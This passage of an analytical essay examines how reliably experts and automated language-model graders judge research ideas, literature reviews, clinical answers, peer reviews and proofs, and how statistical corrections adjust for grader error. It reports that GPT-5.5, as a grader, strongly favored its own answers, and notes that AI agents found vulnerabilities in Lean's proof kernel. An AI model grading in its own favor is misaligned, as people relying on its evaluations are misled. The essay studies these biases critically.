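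The labels for AI-generated ideas are weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote 154 ideas given only the name of a research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the top-rated human idea paired with it. A computer science professor spent about five hours checking 30 pairs, 25 of which the strongest grader had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time. This makes the assumption plausible, but only one person has tested it, on about a fifth of the pairs.

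Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged which idea in each pair was more novel. One prompt told the models that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On the pairs with generated ideas, removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Its verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%).

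Ties counted as wrong, which may explain part of the drop. The sentence about reviewers implies that each pair has a clear winner, so including it may make the grader less likely to call a tie. The sentence was also untrue for these pairs, since no reviewer had seen the generated ideas. But weak labels can't explain the change, because the ideas were the same under both prompts and at most one of two different verdicts can be right.

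Testing a prompt on one model or one kind of idea gives little assurance that it will work on another. On pairs of human ideas, the same change of wording moved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7, but GPT-5.4 was the less steady of the two on the generated ideas.

The same problem affects comparisons between idea-generating systems. Sternlicht and colleagues had graders compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer who tries several prompts and publishes the most flattering result could report a large improvement that doesn't exist.

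### Ranking whole systems

Grading errors on single items can average out when the grades are used to rank systems. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LitReview Arena*, using literature reviews on AI topics. They recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers, matched them to topics they knew, and had them compare anonymous drafts in pairs. People wrote some of the drafts, and nine AI systems wrote the rest. The researchers made about 3,000 comparisons, judging overall usefulness and four narrower qualities each time. The AI systems won 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts.

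A Qwen model then graded 500 of the comparisons with a minimal prompt. These are the rankings for overall usefulness:

| Source of the drafts | Experts' ranking | Automated grader's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
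| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the grader and the experts, and describe graders like this one as substantially misaligned with experts. The rankings in the table correlate at 0.64. The two figures may differ because the reported one uses only the 500 sampled comparisons. The grader's one large error was to rank the human drafts near the bottom, and without them the correlation in the table is 0.97. The grader and the experts chose the same best AI system, and their rankings of the other eight differed only by two swaps of neighbors. Both swaps favored a Qwen system, though the experts had rated the swapped systems almost equally.

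Noise in the experts' judgments can't explain that error. Two experts agreed about overall usefulness 86% of the time. Two automated graders from different companies agreed with each other 75% of the time, but the Qwen grader agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. That last figure is somewhat lower because cases where the experts had no preference count as half an agreement. The automated graders apparently share a preference that the experts don't have.

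Zhao and colleagues improved the grader by giving it examples. Their version, LitJudge, receives past comparisons with similar topics or structures, as well as research gaps that human drafts had identified. Its rank correlation for overall usefulness rose to 0.792, and it also beat a version given the same number of randomly chosen examples. But most of the mismatch came from the human drafts, so LitJudge could have improved a lot just by learning to rank them higher. Testing it on pairs of AI drafts alone would show whether it had learned anything more.

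In medicine, graders had more trouble ranking the AI systems. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians judged answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five criteria, including accuracy and clinical usefulness. OpenEvidence came first on all five. The company behind OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the authors works for it and the statistician did not know which system was which.

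The three general models then graded the same answers, and Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of systems, subtracts the number of pairs in the opposite order from the number in the same order, and divides by the total. Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs in all. The average tau for each grader therefore implies how many pairs it put in the physicians' order:

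| Grader | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |

A random order would get 15 pairs right on average. Feng and colleagues write that the graders generally agreed with the physicians about the best system. But any grader that ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion would get at least 15 pairs right. GPT-5.5 and the combined graders each got fewer than 15, so each must have failed to rank it first on at least one criterion. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on every criterion. Combining the graders did not cancel out that preference.

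Some of the other disagreements between the graders and the physicians mean little. In the physicians' judgments of accuracy, Claude's share of wins minus its share of losses was −1.5 percentage points and Gemini's was −2.1, each with a margin of error of more than 7 points, so the physicians had not established which was better. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. The graders ran with minimal reasoning, so the study may underestimate how well these models can grade.

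### When editors preferred the AI's work

An automated grader that prefers AI writing can be right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, studied a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' draft papers. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, and GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the 134 human ones. King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area they examined. The rate of incorrect claims was also about a third as high in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

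Three former editors of leading journals then judged ten pairs of reviews each without knowing who had written which (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). The editors and the automated grader therefore both preferred the AI reviews overall, whereas human and automated graders had different overall preferences in RQ-Bench and LitReview Arena.

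This result is good evidence about Claude as a reviewer but weak evidence about GPT-5.5 as a grader, because always choosing the AI review would also have matched the editors in 26 of 30 pairs. A better test of the grader would include more pairs in which editors preferred the human review, to check whether the grader chooses it too.

Much of a review's value also lies in finding errors and omissions, which are easier to check than novelty. In an interview published by Stanford HAI, a researcher says AI reviewers are best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check and weaker at judging novelty and significance. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) similarly treats the Harvard result as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, and argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor. King and Worthington did not measure whether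 the papers improved.

### Training a grader on citations

Citations can substitute for scarce expert ratings, because researchers produce them in the course of their work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

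Training raised one Qwen model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training, and a 1.1-point gap on 1,000 test pairs could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 might have had an advantage, since the test papers were old enough for its training data to include writing about them. Tong and colleagues also tested their models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period their training data covered. The same Qwen model scored 83.1%, so at least some of what it learned carried over to new papers.

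These scores are much higher than the 69% for the grader trained on scientists' ratings, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A citation count combines the decisions of many researchers, so it is less noisy than one scientist's opinion, and the papers in each pair had very different counts. Citations also measure something different from scientists' ratings. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly favors a paper about an optimization algorithm over one about synthesizing training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't depend on whether either paper's argument is sound. On a contested question, a grader like this would probably favor the theory with the most active followers.

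### Why the graders fall short

A grader that hasn't read the relevant papers can mistake an old idea for a new one. But missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem, because access to the literature didn't help much in Sternlicht and colleagues' study. Adding five related abstracts to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web without limit, cost ten times as much to run and scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which had only the five abstracts.

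Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which the grader's verdict was correct without related papers but wrong with them. In one, the grader had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel. Given a separate paper on each concept, it had the facts it needed but misjudged how much they mattered, and dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients.

Clustering scores in a narrow range doesn't by itself change their correlation with a scientist's ratings. A grader whose scores were always 5 plus a fifth of the scientist's rating would correlate perfectly with the scientist. Rounding is what weakens the correlation, because ideas that deserve 6.1 and 6.4 both get a 6. Direct comparisons avoid the rounding, but in Sternlicht and colleagues' study they still produced many ties, in some settings on more than a third of pairs even for Claude Opus 4.6.

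A bias toward polished wording is consistent with the results for LitReview Arena, where the grader ranked people's drafts far too low but put the AI systems in nearly the right order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the grader treated language models' fluency as quality. Such a bias would also fit the RQ-Bench experts' comment that generated questions imitate the form of a research gap without being very original. But style doesn't explain why the prompt's wording affects the verdicts. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea in a common format, the verdicts became even less stable.

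Noisy expert judgments probably explain much of the low agreement on single ideas and research questions, but they can't explain why automated graders and experts have opposite overall preferences, because random noise would not consistently favor the AI's work. To separate the possible causes, researchers could rewrite human and AI ideas in one style, get ratings from at least three specialists for each idea, and run the grader with several prompts. If the grader still preferred the AI's ideas when the specialists did not, neither writing style nor noise in the ratings would explain the disagreement.

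## Checking expert verdicts against later results

In most of these tests the experts' ratings were the standard, so nobody could tell whether the experts were right. Researchers can sometimes check the ratings later, by carrying out a proposal to see whether it works or by having a computer check a proof line by line.

### Grading ideas before anyone tries them

Two linked studies followed research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, from written proposal to experiment. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 NLP researchers to compare human ideas with a language model's. All the ideas concerned prompting, or ways of instructing a language model, because researchers can test such ideas quickly and cheaply.

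Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea within ten days, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic as each of these. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 5% that remained. The study's first author chose a third set of 49 by hand from the agent's candidates. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time.

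Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, produced 298 reviews. These are the average scores out of ten:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Testing it all three ways guards against the problem in the cuprate study, where one expert's habits could affect many scores. None of the AI's other leads was significant in all three tests for both sets of AI ideas.

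The human ideas may not have been the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also didn't agree much with each other. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66.0% on the same measure for papers at NeurIPS 2021.

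Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well overall even if the reviewer rated its feasibility low.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Participants chose their topics but received an idea at random, without learning who had written it. Each spent about 100 hours on the project over up to three months. They could change datasets and other experimental details but not the proposed method, and they wrote up the results in a short paper. Another 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

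| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended lower on all four, but those final gaps are not significant when each project counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI's lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

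The effectiveness scores come closest to a real test, because reviewers first predicted the results and later read them. On the second form, a 3 meant a method was mostly on par with existing ones and a 5 meant mixed results. Ideas from both sources averaged between 3 and 5, so the typical idea from either did not work very well.

Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers who saw the results complained about missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked. Six AI ideas also lost a selling point when the researchers carrying them out replaced the planned human evaluation with automated grading to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the findings.

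Chance may explain part of the fall. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness by 0.4 to 0.5 points, but among the ideas that researchers carried out, they led by 1.17 points. Some of that extra lead was probably luck, because the AI ideas happened to get generous reviewers and the human ideas harsh ones. Such luck doesn't carry over to a new set of reviewers, an effect called regression to the mean. If all the extra lead was luck, it would account for about 40% of the difference between the two groups' falls in effectiveness. This explanation doesn't work for novelty, because the AI ideas' lead among those carried out was about the same as in the full study.

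The averages also don't show whether reviewers could pick out the individual ideas that would work. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. Pooling the two groups gives about 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.41.

Noisy reviews would weaken the correlation even if both panels were judging the same quality. Suppose one reviewer's reliability was 0.2 for the written ideas, as in the Norwegian grant reviews, and 0.34 for the finished papers, as in journals. Averaging three reviews of each idea and four of each paper would raise these reliabilities to 0.43 and 0.67, and the highest expected correlation would be √(0.43 × 0.67) = 0.54. This is above the interval, so under these assumptions noise alone doesn't explain why the predictions were so poor.

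The later scores are still experts' opinions, so the study mainly compares grades given without evidence with grades given with it. It covers one kind of research and a model from 2024. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, though only one stopped because the idea was too vague. Participants also spent 19 fewer hours on the average AI idea, but reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas.

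### Grading proposals with this in mind

Researchers can ask reviewers how likely an idea is to work and, separately, how valuable it would be if it did. Reviewers who assume that the idea will work answer only the second question. Suppose idea A would be worth 9 points and has a 20% chance of working, while idea B would be worth 6 and has a 60% chance. A reviewer who assumes success would prefer A. But if a failure is worth nothing, multiplying value by probability gives 1.8 for A and 3.6 for B. Researchers can also check the probabilities against the results once the experiments are done.

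Checking expert verdicts against later results is expensive. The 298 reviews of the written ideas cost about $7,500. At the follow-up study's rates of pay, carrying out 43 ideas cost about $114,000, plus computing and another $9,000 for the second round of reviews. Most evaluators could afford to test only a sample, and they should draw it at random. If they test only the highest-rated ideas, the narrow range of scores will make it hard to tell whether the ratings predict results.

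### When the graders had written the original papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished AI paper and had the paper's own authors grade the agent's completed research. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

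One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table has shifted away from what a prediction model can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. On a six-point scale, the persona paper received a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

Anyone can check some of the faults against the papers. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit. The persona paper had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original authors' paper.

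The most serious objections were about evidence and reasoning. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the detector project, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Readers without Nguyen's expertise can follow that objection, and the agent's own final review had raised it too. If someone later built a working detector based on such signals, that would refute the agent's conclusion.

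Other grounds depend more on the grader's judgment. David Africa called the persona paper's experiments "bizarre", and both graders gave their papers 2 out of 4 for significance. Outsiders could reasonably disagree with these judgments, especially since both graders had already chosen their own approach to the same question.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they co-authored the evaluation. A member of its core team had co-written the original detector paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was not blinded and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They argue that the papers were too poor for these biases to matter, and they invite other experts to judge the released materials.

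However, the detector paper was still unpublished when the study came out, so the team withheld the agent's version and its detailed logs. Outsiders could therefore check the milder rejection more fully than the stronger one.

Some of a grader's suspicions can be checked against the logs. Africa wrote that the persona results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The team's timeline shows that the agent dropped its planned headline claim after a disappointing test, and that a later experiment overturned the replacement claim. But the team found no evidence that the agent had hidden or misrepresented any experiments. Changing a claim to fit new evidence is reasonable if the paper explains what changed.

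The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same problems as the experts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. The human graders' verdicts have a similar weakness, because the graders did not assess any good papers under the same conditions. A stronger test would be to send the agent's paper and the original authors' draft to specialists who don't know which is which.

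### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematics allows a much more complete check. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

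The three withdrawals therefore reflect one mistake. They also don't show the collection's error rate, because specialists could hardly have read all 722 papers closely in a day.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, reports that the three withdrawn papers had none. The code contains a precise statement of a theorem and a proof, which a small program called the kernel accepts only if every step follows from the rules. A sign error that broke the argument would cause the proof to be rejected.

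The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that is false, because it refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem is true only because it covers no cases, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

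Lean code may also prove something other than a paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code in the OpenAI release, the code did not even state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's main result is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

That can be a lot of work. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code for its definitions. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because wrong definitions would often have made the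 theorem false.

The kernel can contain mistakes. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it, so Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that rules out programming mistakes in its checking method, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A faulty compiler could still affect it, so its developer also produced a version in another programming language, where the same fault is unlikely. Graders who don't share a blind spot are useful for the same reason.

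In November 2026 an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, and people rushing to verify it used the new checker, con-leche. Its developer recounts this in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

### What is left for mathematicians to grade

A formal proof doesn't show whether a theorem is important, whether its main idea is new, or whether the paper properly credits earlier work. In August 2026, mathematicians objected that OpenAI's papers fell short of academic standards, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The proof-checking kernel could help to verify the results' correctness, but not whether the papers met those standards.

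When a proof has no formal version, experts must also judge whether it is correct. First Proof is a set of ten research problems written by leading specialists, and an internal OpenAI model attempted all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Each attempt is a long argument in a specialized field, and a gap may be visible only to someone who works in that field. By August, OpenAI was also formalizing its proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results for which the model wrote Lean versions too.

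Formal proofs could help researchers measure how well experts grade informal ones. Specialists would grade written proofs without seeing the Lean code, and researchers would compare their grades with the results of Lean's check. A specialist who rejected a written proof could be right even if the Lean version passed, because whoever formalized it might have fixed a gap in the original. To measure how often experts accept flawed proofs, the sample would also need to include some, such as correct proofs in which researchers have planted a sign error.

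### Predicting results

Experiments rarely settle a question as completely as a proof does, but experts and models can both commit themselves to a forecast before the result is known. One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

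Kirgis and colleagues collected forecasts from twelve of their collaborators before running the agents. The median forecasts were a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance and a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original authors. Neither paper came close to acceptance, but the original authors considered a few minor findings relevant. The two medians have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16, averaging 0.125.

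That is better than always forecasting 50%, but two questions are far too few to show skill. Even the 30% forecast is hard to fault, because if it applied to each paper independently, the chance of two rejections was 0.7² = 49%.

The survey also asked what would go wrong:

| Prediction | People who expected it | Outcome, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Happened |
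| A loop of errors that the agent couldn't resolve | 9 of 11 | Did not happen |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Happened |
| Selective use of results | 7 of 11 | No evidence of hidden or misrepresented results |
| Misreporting an experiment's success | 4 of 11 | None in the final papers |

The majority view among the experts was right about the shortcuts, formatting and misreporting, but too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. They knew the field and the agents' setup, but not the two research questions. Their mixed record fits DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that expertise in the field made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts of social science experiments.

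To compare experts with a model, researchers would give both descriptions of the same experiments, because one set may be easier to predict than another, and score their predictions against the results. The results must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce them instead of predicting them. Experts have a similar advantage if they have heard the results at a conference, so unpublished experiments are the safest choice.

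Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past research to estimate whether an idea will work without testing it. Published papers are a biased source because researchers are more likely to write up ideas that succeeded. A model trained only on them could become too optimistic, like the reviewers who assumed the experiments would go well. The 43 executed projects are more useful than such a small sample would usually be, because they include failures that might never have been published.

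### When no result has settled the debate

No experiment can yet show whether a quantum critical point causes the odd metallic behavior of the cuprates, but researchers can still check parts of a grader's judgment. In the earlier example, a supporter and a skeptic disagreed about whether linear resistance over a wide range of doping counted against an answer's conclusion. Better measurements of that range would help show which of them had graded this point correctly.

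Forecasts help most where the two sides expect different results. Suppose researchers who believe a critical point exists give an 80% chance that a new experiment will find a certain signal, and skeptics give 40%. If the signal appears, the result favors the believers' view by two to one. If both sides had said 80%, both would have forecast well, but the result would not favor either view. A grader can therefore forecast routine experiments very well without showing any ability to judge the central dispute.

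Researchers can also check expert verdicts against disputes that have since been settled. For example, they could collect referees' reports written before physicists revised the early case for s-wave pairing in some cuprates, and see which referees had noticed the weaknesses in the evidence. Asking today's specialists to grade the old arguments would be less informative because they already know the outcome, as do models trained on the later papers. Settled disputes may also be a poor guide to current ones, because they ended when someone found a decisive measurement, and the evidence in debates that remain open may be the hardest to interpret.

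The earlier check for graders who favor their own side also helps here. A grader who doubts that a critical point exists, but gives full marks to a strong case for one and marks down weak arguments against it, is probably not grading by the conclusion alone.

Experts' verdicts will be easier to check later if they record what findings would change their grades. The skeptic who failed the answer's conclusion might write, "I would give this point if the resistance stopped being linear a short way from the critical doping." An experiment could then show whether the grade should change, even if physicists still disagree about the cause.

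## Using a small set of expert grades to correct many automated ones

Few evaluators can wait for a later experiment or pay experts to grade thousands of answers. A practical compromise is to have an automated grader score every answer and experts grade a random sample. Researchers compare the two sets of grades on the sample to see how far off the automated grader is on average, then use that difference to correct the overall result. The corrected figure estimates what the result would have been if these experts had graded every answer, so it includes any mistakes they share.

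### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an automated grader passes 60% of a system's answers. On the experts' sample, it passed 90% of the good answers (its sensitivity) and failed 70% of the bad ones (its specificity). If *θ* is the true share of good answers, the grader's passes come from 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones:

0.60 = 0.90*θ* + 0.30(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

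*θ* = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

Only half of the answers are good. Out of 100, the grader passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader with the same error rates to show that the direction of the bias depends on the share of a system's answers that are good. The raw pass rate is too high when that share is below 75% and too low when it is above. A system with 20% good answers gets a raw pass rate of 42%, and one with 90% gets 84%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 42.

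The corrected rate is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity come from a small sample. If the automated grader scores 1,000 answers and the experts' sample contains 100 good and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 60%. Estimating the rate from 200 expert grades alone would give a standard error of only 3.5 points, so in this example the experts' work yields a more precise estimate without the automated grader.

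Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is better than using expert grades alone, assuming that automated grades are plentiful. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be more than about 85% accurate. At 90%, the correction is better only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark.

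They also give an example in which about 200 expert grades produce an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example, the automated grader passes 30% of the answers. Given these error rates, that means almost none of the answers are good, and the interval stops at zero. When half of the answers are good, an interval that narrow takes about 640 expert grades.

### Correcting an average score

For scores on a scale, researchers can use prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced. Suppose an automated grader scores 1,100 answers from 0 to 2, and experts also grade 100 of them, chosen at random. The grader's average on the other 1,000 is 1.40. On the 100 answers graded by both, the experts' scores are on average 0.25 lower than the grader's, so the corrected average is 1.40 − 0.25 = 1.15.

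If the automated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the differences have one of 0.5, the standard error is

√(0.5²/100 + 0.6²/1,000) = 0.053

On their own, 100 expert scores with a standard deviation of 0.7 would give a standard error of 0.7/√100 = 0.070. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with expert grades alone would take about 170 of them, so the automated scores have added the equivalent of 70 expert grades. The uncorrected average, 1.40 ± 0.04, would look far more precise, but it would be centered on the wrong value.

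This method can also do worse than experts alone. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.082. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the automated scores a weight, *w*:

corrected average = experts' average on the sample + *w* × (grader's average on the other answers − grader's average on the sample)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *w* = 0 leaves out the automated scores. The best weight depends on how closely the expert and automated scores are correlated. In the first example it is 0.76, which makes the estimate from 100 expert grades as precise as one from about 187 expert grades alone. With the noisier differences, the best weight falls to about 0.27. Given enough data to estimate the weight well, the mixture should be no less precise than the expert grades alone.

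Collecting more automated scores soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number of them, the 100 expert grades in the first example would give an estimate only as precise as 204 expert grades would alone, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of expert grades.

The formulas also help researchers decide how many expert grades to collect. To reach a standard error of 0.05, experts would have to grade 196 answers without automated scores, or about 106 with 1,000 automated scores and the best weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas for this calculation and warns that treating automated scores as if they were expert grades makes the planned sample too small.

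Weighted prediction-powered inference also works for pass-or-fail grades. With the grader from the earlier example, it would make 200 expert grades worth up to 320, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula made them worth fewer than 200. The formula uses the expert grades only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to estimate the share of good answers directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

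### What the experts' sample has to match

The Rogan-Gladen formula has an advantage when the experts' grades come from a different batch of answers. Suppose 75% of the answers in an earlier batch were good. The grader would also pass 75% of them, because its two kinds of error would cancel out. The average difference between its grades and the experts' would be zero, so prediction-powered inference would leave the new batch's pass rate at 60%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give the correct 50% if the grader's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

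An automated grader's errors often vary with the kind of question. Suppose the grader is 0.10 points too generous on 700 factual questions and 0.60 points too generous on 300 questions about inference, so its average error is 0.25. If experts grade 50 answers of each kind, the grader's average error in that sample is 0.35, and subtracting it from an automated average of 1.40 gives 1.05 instead of 1.15. Researchers can fix this by calculating the error for each kind of question separately and weighting the two 70 to 30. They can't fix it if the experts chose which answers to grade, because nobody knows how the automated grades would have differed from expert grades on the answers they skipped.

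For the Rogan-Gladen formula, it can help to have more bad answers than good ones in the expert-graded sample, or the reverse, depending on where the automated grader makes more mistakes. But if researchers find the extra bad answers by picking those the automated grader failed, they will bring in too many good answers that it wrongly failed, and its sensitivity will look lower than it is.

The expert grades used to calculate the correction should also be separate from those used to choose the grading prompt. If researchers adjust the prompt until the automated grades match 100 expert grades, then calculate the correction from the same 100, the automated and expert grades will differ less on those answers than on others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this kind of reuse makes confidence intervals too narrow.

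### When one correction reverses a ranking

Experts' time is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the grader's errors on one system and apply the correction to all of them. This fails if the grader favors one system. Suppose it recognizes 90% of good answers from both A and B, but catches 70% of A's bad answers and only 50% of B's:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 50% | 45% |
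| Automated pass rate | 60% | 68% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 63% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 50% | 45% |

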